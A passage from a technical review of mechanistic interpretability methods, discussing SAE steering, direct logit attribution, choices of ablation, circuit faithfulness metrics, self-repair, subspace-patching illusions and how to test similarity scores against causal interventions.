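Discarding latents with low output scores made steering towards a chosen concept more successful. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over previously published SAE results on a public benchmark. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the best filtered scores were about 1.9 times as high in one layer (0.546 against 0.293) and 1.2 times as high in another (0.470 against 0.387). Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both. The output score is useful for choosing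 among latents, but choosing well accounts for only part of the reported two- to threefold gain.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the latents most correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering towards it. But latents with directions similar to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, so resemblance gave some information about a latent's effect.

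Interventions on latents need care too. Many experiments edit a latent's activation and then replace the model's activation with the SAE's whole reconstruction, which also discards everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends changing only the latent's own contribution:

new activation = old activation + (new latent activation − old latent activation) × decoder direction

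This isolates the effect of the edit, but the edited activation may still be unlike any the model normally produces. One successful edit also doesn't show that a label holds in general. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that the same intervention can have different effects in different contexts, so a latent need not always raise the same tokens.

### Crediting a component with part of an answer

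A latent's direction promotes the tokens with which it has the largest dot products. Direct attribution computes the same dot products for what a head or layer adds to the residual stream on a particular input.

Normalisation complicates this, because the model rescales the final stream before it computes the logits. Many current models divide the stream by *s*, the square root of the average of its squared numbers, and then multiply each number by a learned constant, which one can include in the answer's direction. The trouble is that *s* depends on all the components together. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that the rescaling becomes a linear step if *s* counts as a constant. Researchers therefore run the model normally, record *s*, and treat it as fixed:

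credit for an answer = (component's output · answer's direction) / *s*

All the components' credits, including that of the token's original embedding, then add up exactly to the answer's logit, apart from any constant the model adds. Researchers often compare two answers by subtracting one answer's direction from the other's, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

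Freezing *s* makes the components' credits add up to the logit, but a component's credit then doesn't predict what would happen without it. Suppose a head adds (3, 1), everything else adds (1, 3), and the answer's direction is (0, 1). The final stream is (4, 4), *s* is 4, and the answer's logit is 1, of which the head is credited with 0.25. Without the head, the stream is (1, 3) and *s* falls to 2.24, so the logit rises to 1.34. The head added to the answer's direction but added more to another, which reduced the answer's share of the rescaled stream.

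### When the credit misleads

Later layers can erase what a component wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in the first layer of a small four-layer model whose output stayed in the stream until six heads in the third layer removed about 91% of it. When the researchers hid the first head's output from the third layer's heads, most of the erasure stopped, so those heads were reading the output and writing its opposite. Direct attribution gives one component a large positive score and the others large negative scores, even though little of the output remains in the final stream. On 30 text samples, the first head's scores and the erasing heads' scores had a correlation of −0.70.

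Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts on which the first head received credit for the right answer. One prompt, about something in a cupboard, ended with "either on the top or on the", and the model completed it with "bottom". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its credit for "bottom" over "top" hardly changed. The head's output happens to point towards "bottom" whatever the text is about, so its credit isn't evidence that it computed the answer. Four other heads with high credit on these prompts responded strongly to the replacement, as expected of heads that use the text. This is one unusual head in a tiny model, and the researchers chose the answers to suit it, so the example can't show how common the problem is.

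Comparing a component's credit across inputs removes any part that is the same for every input. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* studies heads that rule out digits in a number-placement puzzle, and compares each head's contribution to a digit's logit when that digit is already present in a given row or column and when it is not. For two heads, the differences were 1.4 and 1.7 in the part of the grid where each head specialised, and about 0.2 in the opposite direction elsewhere. A fixed preference for one digit would have cancelled out. Erasure could still make the comparison misleading if the erased output varied with the puzzle.

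Direct attribution can also give a component too little credit, because it omits the component's effects through later components. In the three-block network from the theorem about low-scoring layers, block 2 adds 1 to the first number, and block 3 then adds 100 times that number. Ignoring normalisation, direct attribution gives block 2 a credit of 1 for the correct class and block 3 a credit of 100. Removing block 2 takes away all 101, because block 3 has nothing to amplify. A component whose output is at right angles to every answer's direction would get no credit, even if a later head needed that output to find the answer.

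Dot products can also mislead in early layers. The stream starts as a code for the current token and only gradually becomes a prediction of the next one, so an early output may not yet use the same directions for the same meanings as the final stream. For example, the "primary" latent's direction has large dot products with forms of the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model write "school". Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that labels based on promoted tokens predicted a latent's effect less well in early layers and improved with depth. Many early latents still promote a coherent set of tokens, so a coherent list isn't enough to show that the dot products describe the effect.

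### Does attribution agree with patching?

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared attribution with patching in reward models, which score the answers of language models during training. A reward model outputs one number, so attribution has a single direction to use. Nadaf split each of two 32-layer models into 64 components, an attention part and an MLP per layer. Given a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, patching replaced a component's activations on the better answer with those on the worse one. The table shows the rank correlation between the size of a component's attribution credit and the size of its patching effect.

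| Type of answer pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

If attribution were a good substitute for patching, these correlations would be close to 1. On the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the three components with the highest attribution scores were the last three MLPs, while the three with the largest patching effects were all in the first two layers.

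However, each correlation in the table comes from a single pair of answers. Nadaf used about 695 pairs per model elsewhere in the study but only the first pair of each type for this comparison, and lists this as a limitation. The average of −0.256 is therefore based on three pairs, which provide little evidence about whether the true correlation is negative or merely weak.

The method probably exaggerates the disagreement as well. Attribution was measured only at the last token, whereas patching replaced a component's activations at every token. Replacing an early MLP's output at every token changes much of the later layers' input, so early layers were bound to have large effects. Nadaf suggests that the late MLPs had patching effects near zero because parallel paths compensated for them. This can't be true of the last MLP, since only normalisation comes after it. Its contribution may have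 been similar for both answers, so that swapping it changed little, or the two measures may have used different scales.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, made a much larger and better-matched comparison. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, DeepMind's language model, and a whole dataset of prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. At the last token, they measured each attention layer's and MLP's credit for the model's preferred answer, and how much that answer's logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

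A layer's credit and the loss from removing it agreed well only in the late layers. This makes sense, because few layers come after a late layer to pass on its effects or erase its output. In the rest of the network the correlation was low, and for most prompts and layers the credit was larger than the loss. McGrath and colleagues had expected the loss to be larger, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. Part of the gap arises because later layers compensate for a missing one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with a head whose credit is 0.5 but whose removal causes a loss of only 0.2. So the evidence from language models indicates that attribution is a reasonable guide near the output but a poor one in earlier layers, which is a more limited conclusion than Nadaf's figures suggest.

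Attribution patching, a faster approximation that uses gradients, often agrees with full patching more closely, partly because the gradient takes later layers into account. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared the two methods on the heads of Llama-3.1-70B and found a correlation of 0.98 between the sizes of the effects. The rank correlation was only 0.60, but the methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, so they disagreed mostly about the order of heads that hardly matter. The two methods don't agree this closely on every model. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, the rank correlation was 0.97 for one model but only 0.25 for another, even with one type of input change excluded.

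Direct attribution isn't always wrong when it disagrees with patching, because a researcher may want to know only what a component contributes directly. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts that contain contradictory examples, and uses direct attribution to find the heads that resolve the conflict. If someone patches a head that only detects the contradiction, using its activation from a consistent prompt, the conflict disappears. Patching would then wrongly identify that head as one that resolves the conflict, whereas direct attribution measures what each head adds towards an answer while the conflict is still present.

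## Can the causal measure itself be trusted?

Most of the evidence against similarity scores depends on taking the result of an intervention as the right answer. For example, layer 16 of OLMo is evidence against Block Influence only if the accuracy lost by skipping the layer is a good measure of what the layer does.

### What replaces the missing part

An ablation has to put something in place of the activation it removes. Common choices are:

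- **Zero ablation**: zeros.
- **Mean ablation**: the average activation over a set of inputs.
- **Resample ablation**: the activation from another input, chosen at random.
- **Counterfactual ablation**: the activation from an input that differs only in the detail of interest, such as the same sentence with other names.
- **Optimal ablation**: a single constant, which gradient descent chooses to keep the model's outputs as close as possible to the original ones.

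Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the half of inputs where the right answer is A, and 6 on the half where it is B. The model assigns the right answer a probability of 90% in both cases, and its log-odds change linearly with the activation.

| Replacement | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Zero | 5.39 |
| Activation from a random input | 1.10 |
| Mean activation (5) | 0.59 |
| Best constant (also 5) | 0.59 |

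When the activation is 5, the model favors neither answer. A random replacement gives it the wrong signal half the time, and replacing the activation with zero makes it assign A a probability near 1 on every input. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call losing information "deletion" and adding misleading information "spoofing". They argue that a part's importance should reflect only deletion.

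Optimal ablation provably does the least damage of any method whose replacement doesn't depend on the input. The damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from individual constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. So any extra damage from another such method must come from spoofing.

To see how much this matters, they ablated attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 on a task called indirect object identification. The model has to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John sat down, John handed the menu to" with the name that appears only once.

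| Method | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation was therefore spoofing. Zero ablation ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation.

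Optimal ablation doesn't suit every purpose, because the constant it substitutes can preserve anything that is the same for all inputs in the task. For example, setting the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero badly damages the model, but fixing them at their usual values does no harm, so they would score as nearly unimportant under optimal ablation.

Skipping a layer is a zero ablation of what the layer adds. The 66% loss from skipping layer 16 of OLMo could mean that the layer computes something vital about each input, adds a constant that later layers rely on, or both.

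### Six choices in testing a circuit

A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly carries out a task within a larger model. Researchers usually test one by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices in such a test:

1. the size of the units, such as layers, heads or neurons
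2. whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along particular connections
3. the replacement value
4. the token positions
5. whether to damage an ordinary run or repair a run on an altered input
6. whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made all the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the best-known circuit, the one for the name task in GPT-2. The usual measure is the gap between the circuit's logits for the right name and the other name, as a percentage of the same gap in the full model. The original researchers had reported 87%, using mean ablation of whole components at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues cut connections instead, which more closely matches how the circuit was described, the median rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred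 the right name more strongly than the full model did. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores.

The choice of replacement can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so its workings were known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The only information the model uses from one connection to an attention head is the position of each token. These positions are the same for every input, so the connection appears unnecessary under resampling, which preserves them, but essential under zero ablation, which removes them.

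An earlier study tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model. The methods relied on resampling, but the study graded them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and they seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit that resampling requires and had all three work with connections, each one found the circuit perfectly.

Some choices are still better than others. Someone who describes a circuit as a set of connections, for instance, should test it by cutting connections. But the researcher has to decide whether knowing a token's position is part of the task, because the experiment can't settle that.

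### When later components make up for the loss

A part can also seem less important than it is when removed, because later components compensate for its absence. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath and colleagues named one form the Hydra effect, in which removing one attention layer causes another to compensate. They found this effect even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might train it to compensate.

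*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extended this result to single heads and ordinary text. Self-repair appeared in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from the final normalisation. Removing a head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, and the normalisation then scales up everything that remains. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most directly, this happened on 91% with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

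Whether an ablation understates a part's role depends on how the repair works. Suppose a head adds 2 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.5. A backup component, normally idle, may add 1.5 when the head is missing. The head then supplies the full 2 in an ordinary run, and the ablation understates its contribution. Or a later component may always cancel three quarters of what the head adds. The head's net contribution is then 0.5 even in an ordinary run, so the ablation measures its total effect correctly and direct attribution overstates it.

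Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found evidence for the second possibility. They gave four language models pairs of statements that differed in one detail, so that one was true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied these neurons' activations on a scale where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the other statement in the pair, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict:

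contribution ≈ constant + slope × position on the scale

A backup should do nothing until most of the signal is gone, whereas a component that always opposes the signal should change steadily as the signal shrinks. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at signal scales of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

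The evidence from Ahmad and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that self-repair has a single explanation. They mainly studied one task and chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Their test points also lie between the fitted ones, where many smooth curves would do as well as a line. Still, their results are hard to reconcile with backups that switch on suddenly. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that in a vision model, compensation depends on what the removed block computed, not just on the size of the change.

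The same scale shows a problem with zero ablation. Suppose a neuron has activation 8 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Relative to the midpoint of 6, the signals are +2 for "true" and −2 for "false". Zero corresponds to −6, three times as strong a signal for "false" as the false statement produces. Setting the neuron to zero to remove its signal would therefore reverse that signal on the true statement and strengthen it on the false one.

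### Activations the model never produces

Neither statement produces an activation of zero, either. An unnatural activation can cause damage mostly unrelated to the part's normal role, or produce the expected result for the wrong reason.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an intervention can push activations outside their natural range. Suppose a model's activations always lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Combining the first number from the activation (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is at a distance of 1.41. Swapping individual numbers is certain to stay within the natural range only if every combination of values can occur naturally.

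They also measured the problem in real language models, using three kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction, and patching along a learned direction. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance that one set of points has to move to match another. In all three cases, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a natural comparison set was. This shows that the activations changed in unnatural ways, but not that the conclusions drawn from them were wrong.

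A small example from the same paper shows how a causal measure could be wrong. A network has three hidden units and chooses class A if their sum is above zero, and class B otherwise. To change the network's choice from B to A, a researcher adds the difference between the average activations of the two classes, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
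| A, first kind: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second kind: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first kind: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second kind: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first kind, after the addition | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second kind, after the addition | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention works on both kinds of B, but on the first kind it works entirely through unit 3, which is never active on a natural input. Its success there is therefore no evidence of how the network normally recognises A. Grant and colleagues extend the example to show that the same change can produce A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, so testing only a few contexts could miss the problem.

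Unnatural activations can also be harmless, for instance when they differ from natural ones only in directions that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues stress that whether they matter depends on the claim being made. To reduce the problem, they also trained the learned direction to keep altered activations close to natural ones. On an artificial task, this cut the earth mover's distance between the two from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with or without it. Across runs on this kind of task, larger distances went with worse results on unfamiliar classes (R² = 0.73). Keeping activations closer to natural ones reduces the risk of activating unused pathways but doesn't rule it out.

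### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

The most disputed example involves patching along a single direction instead of replacing a whole activation. If *v* is a direction of length 1, the patch is

new activation = old activation + (other input's activation · *v* − old activation · *v*) × *v*

Researchers often find *v* with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to look for a direction that makes the patch change the output as intended.

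Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if Mary's name comes first in the sentence and −1 if John's does, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0, but the model would switch its answer if this number rose to 1. Patching from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) gives (0, 1), which switches the answer. Patching either number alone, or the whole activation, doesn't change the answer. The diagonal patch uses the difference in the first number to change the second, creating a link between them that doesn't exist in ordinary runs.

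In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) call this an interpretability illusion and report it in GPT-2. They looked for a direction that records which name comes first in the name task, both in layer 8's MLP and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

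| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation uses | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects, as expected if the direction is part of the normal computation. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the unused part, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer.

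Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern when they patched facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching a learned direction in an MLP could make the model complete a fact about one subject with the answer for another, while patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. They expect the problem to be common, because it can arise in any MLP between two components that pass information through the residual stream. The problem could also explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

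Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these pathways are facts about how a network works, and that a good method should be able to find them. They also point out that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction may have an unused part.

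Their main counterexample is a network that copies its input *x*. Its hidden activation is (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, so the third number carries the signal. Patching the third number from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 5, as it should. Patching only the connected part of the third number's direction gives 1.8, so the test would wrongly call that direction an illusion.

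This counterexample depends on leaving the connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), shorter than length 1. The patching formula requires rescaling it to length 1. Patching then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the direction passes the test. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale the vectors. They say this would make the apparent illusion larger, but in their example rescaling removes the illusion.

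Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's choice of name on only 4.2% of prompts, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream patch. They take this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and note that a patch can halve the gap between two nearly tied answers without changing the model's choice. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair, so a direction might only produce the desired answer for that pair. They say themselves that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

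The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, their patches changed the model's choice of name on about 70% of prompts in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Neither group thinks the model normally relies on this MLP for the position of the names. They disagree about whether a dormant pathway is a misleading artefact or a discovery about the network. Finding one can be useful to someone who wants to control the model, but it is misleading as an account of how the model normally finds the answer. Comparing the patch with a patch of the whole activation, as in the table, is a simple way to catch the problem.

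### Averages that hide opposite effects

Even if every intervention is sound, averaging the results can be misleading. If amplifying a feature raises the right answer's logit by 2 on 60 prompts and lowers it by 1 on 40, the average is a rise of 0.8.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes two real cases. In the first, an SAE latent seemed to matter for the whole name task but was involved only when the repeated name came first. In the second, adding a direction to the activations smoothly shifted a model's average answer about gun rights but had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant fraction of examples.

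Miller and colleagues found that the GPT-2 circuit also matches the full model on average but not on many individual prompts. The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the gap between the two names' logits is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another in the full model, but 3 on both in the circuit. Dividing the average gaps gives 3/3 = 100%, while averaging the two percentages gives (300% + 60%)/2 = 180%. Neither result shows that the circuit is wrong on both prompts. The original study divided the averages, and averaging the percentages instead gives substantially higher scores.

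Reporting the spread as well as the mean would help, though a large spread can have harmless causes. Splitting the data repeatedly until a split explains the spread also risks finding chance patterns.

### Four questions about one attention head

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four questions that researchers often treat as one:

1. Does removing the part harm performance on the task? (necessity)
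2. Can a probe read information about the task from its activation? (decodability)
3. After an ablation, does restoring the original activation repair the damage? (ablation reversal)
4. Does moving the activation to another prompt make the model carry out the first prompt's computation there? (cross-prompt transfer)

Quirke tested attention heads in three language models on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B added and subtracted clock times. Setting the outputs of five selected heads to zero lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which divides the probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486. A probe could distinguish the kinds of task using the selected heads' activations. Restoring the leading head at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, compared with 6%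 at the answer's tokens.

Although these results suggest that the head signals which operation to perform, it seems to carry more general information about the prompt, which is unsurprising for a head in the model's first layer. If it specifically carried the instruction to add, moving its activation from an addition prompt to a matching subtraction prompt should make the model add. This did raise the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but using an activation from another *subtraction* prompt raised it by 1.338, so the head wasn't specifically carrying that instruction.

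In Quirke's table of representative results, seven other heads or sets of heads passed the first three tests, and all seven failed the fourth. Depending on the case, moving their activations had almost no effect, lowered the source answer's probability, or had no more effect than the controls did.

These failures don't prove that the models have no transferable instruction. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and tested attention heads but not MLPs. The test's sensitivity is also unclear, because adding a direction known to carry a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. The necessity test also used zero ablation, so some of the initial damage may have been spoofing. But the Qwen case shows that a part can be necessary,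 decodable and repairable without carrying the computation those results seem to imply.

### Unstated assumptions

A researcher who concludes from a patch that a part normally causes a behaviour has to assume, among other things, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers on circuits, SAEs, patching and probes to see whether researchers state such assumptions. None of the papers had a section dedicated to its causal assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, though three partly examined how their results would change if one failed.

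Eight of the ten papers also relied fully or partly on a measure of success, such as a large ablation effect, instead of arguing why that measure supported the causal claim. The two exceptions, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, were about ways that causal methods fail.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person classified them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is in the field. They also report that none of the 30 papers in a follow-up had a dedicated section. But the two people who classified those papers saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they couldn't check what the main texts contained. The two often disagreed about what counted as stating an assumption. The follow-up shows at most that abstracts rarely mention causal assumptions.

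### When a score and an intervention disagree

A disagreement between a score and an intervention doesn't by itself show which is wrong. Deleting a layer to make a model smaller gives later layers an unfamiliar residual stream, so all the damage from skipping the layer matters for that purpose, including any that Li and Janson would call spoofing. A low Block Influence score that fails to predict this damage is a bad guide to whether the layer can be deleted.

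Measuring how much the layer computes about each input requires a different test, such as replacing what it adds with an average. If accuracy recovers, the layer mainly supplies a constant that later layers need, and the large loss from skipping it exaggerated how much it computes about individual inputs. If accuracy stays low, the layer's response to each input matters, and it would be wrong to infer from a low score that the layer does little.

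In the simplified three-block network, every input belongs to class 0, and block 2 always adds the same vector. Skipping block 2 (zero ablation) makes every answer wrong, but replacing the vector it adds with the average (mean ablation) changes nothing. In the full theorem, block 2 marks a different position for each class. With two or more classes, replacing what it adds with any constant causes errors, so the theorem's result about low scores doesn't depend on zero ablation.

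## How can a similarity score be tested, and when is it good enough?

A similarity score and an intervention can each mislead, so testing one against the other only works if the intervention fits the claim. Ding and colleagues compared distances between representations with differences in function, and Barez and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for attribution scores. With a few additions, this approach works for most similarity scores:

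1. State the claim precisely enough that a result could contradict it, including the model, the task and the size of effect that matters.
2. Choose the causal measure that fits the claim.
3. Collect components that vary widely in their effects.
4. Change the network in ways whose importance is already known. The score should react to changes that matter and ignore those that don't.
5. Report the rank correlation between the score and the causal measure, with its uncertainty.
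6. Inspect the worst misses individually.
7. Repeat the test on another task and another model.

Variation matters in step 3 because if all the components have similar effects, their order is mostly noise. Even a good score won't reach a correlation of 1 because, as Ding and colleagues point out, a distance has to reflect every important difference between two representations, while a test of function measures only one.

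### Six hypothetical layers

Suppose a researcher wants to shrink a language model and claims that removing any single layer with a Block Influence below 0.05 lowers accuracy on a science exam by at most 3 points. The claim is about deletion, so the right causal measure is the accuracy lost by skipping the layer. For a claim about how much the layers compute, mean ablation would fit better.

The researcher tests six layers on a 1,000-question exam, then on a set of programming problems. Rank 1 is the lowest score or the smallest loss.

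| Layer | Block Influence | Rank by score | Points lost, science | Rank by loss, science | Points lost, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 3 | 24 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the science exam, the squared differences between the ranks add up to 12, so

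rank correlation = 1 − 6 × 12 / (6 × 35) = 0.66

Six layers provide little evidence, even though this result looks respectable. A random ordering would do at least as well about 9% of the time, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 0.96. Narrowing this interval requires more layers, since adding exam questions would make each loss more precise but would hardly change the interval.

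The worst miss is more informative. Layer 3 scores below 0.05, but removing it lowers performance by 24 points, eight times what the claim allows. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of that loss is under 2 points, so sampling error can't explain it. A single layer like this refutes the claim, however high the correlation is. The ordinary correlation between the scores and the losses is only 0.09 because it reflects the size of the miss, while the rank correlation treats it as an error of three places. Both correlations are worth reporting.

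For step 4, suppose that layer 3 receives a vector of length 10 and adds a vector of length 2.9 at right angles to it. If the researcher reverses the sign of what the layer adds, its Block Influence score stays at 0.04, even though the layer now pushes the stream in exactly the wrong direction. If the researcher writes the number 30 into a coordinate that no layer reads, the score falls to 0.004, even though the answers stay the same (ignoring layer normalisation).

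On the programming problems, the rank correlation is exactly 1 and the claim holds for all three low-scoring layers. A researcher who started with these problems might have seen no reason to run the science exam.

Barez and colleagues suggest further measures for claims that a ranking can't test. If a score is supposed to predict the size of an effect, they take the average absolute difference between score and effect. They also measure coverage, the share of inputs on which removing a component has an effect above some minimum, because an average over inputs can hide a component that matters on only a few of them.

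To check whether an effect survives rewording, some researchers divide its variance across paraphrases by the mean of its squared values and subtract the result from 1. Effects of 3 and 1 on two versions of a sentence give 0.8, while effects of 2 and −2 give 0. They also recommend comparing every ablation with the removal of random components of the same size. Scores that can be above zero by chance also need a baseline computed on shuffled data.

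### Models with a known mechanism

In an ordinary trained model, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the test compares two measures that could both be wrong. Researchers can avoid this by training a model to contain a mechanism they have chosen. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does this with the name task. Each method gives every connection in the model an importance score. The method is then graded by the probability that a random connection inside the chosen circuit scores higher than a random one outside it, so a perfect method gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

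They also tested the methods on ordinary models, which have no answer key. For each method, they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and gave everything outside the circuit its activations from an altered input. They then computed

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is the difference between the logits of two answers. The final result is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better.

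One of the methods, information flow routes, is a similarity score. It gives a connection a high score if the vector one component writes resembles the vector the next one reads. The table compares it with exact activation patching and two gradient-based approximations.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, names (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, names (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice (lower is better) |
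|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching with averaged gradients | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

On the known circuit, the similarity score was about as good as the gradient methods, but on ordinary models it was much worse. Across all 11 combinations of ordinary model and task, its average distance was about 0.56, compared with 0.08 for attribution patching and 0.72 for random scores. A known mechanism gives researchers a clear correct answer to test a score against, but a network trained to contain a tidy circuit may be unusually easy to analyse.

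The gradient methods did better partly because of how the circuits were graded. They estimated the effect of the same kind of replacement that Mueller and colleagues later used to judge the circuits. When attribution patching used average activations instead, its result on GPT-2 was 0.28, the same as the similarity score's. On Qwen's name task, its result was 0.19, still far ahead of the similarity score's.

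Exact patching's poor results in some tests are surprising, because it measures each connection's effect directly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Noise from too few examples would normally push the result on the known circuit towards 0.5, not down to 0.28, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

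MIB also tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside a model, such as the carried 1 in addition. If someone takes the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, and inserts it while the model computes 17 + 25, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. SAE latents were no better than individual neurons for this kind of swap. In the best layer of Gemma-2, the model gave the predicted answer 46% of the time with latents and 45% with neurons. In Llama-3.1, it did so 60% of the time with latents and 64% with neurons.

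### How many interventions are enough?

Researchers often report the result of an intervention as a single number, although it comes from a limited sample of inputs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to attach confidence intervals. For any measure between 0 and 1, the average over *n* independent runs is, with 95% confidence, within

√(ln 40 / 2*n*)

of the true average. An error of at most 0.05 therefore takes 738 runs, and an error of at most 0.01 takes 18,445.

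This formula is valid only if the researcher chooses *n* in advance. A researcher who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Asiaee therefore recommends confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results.

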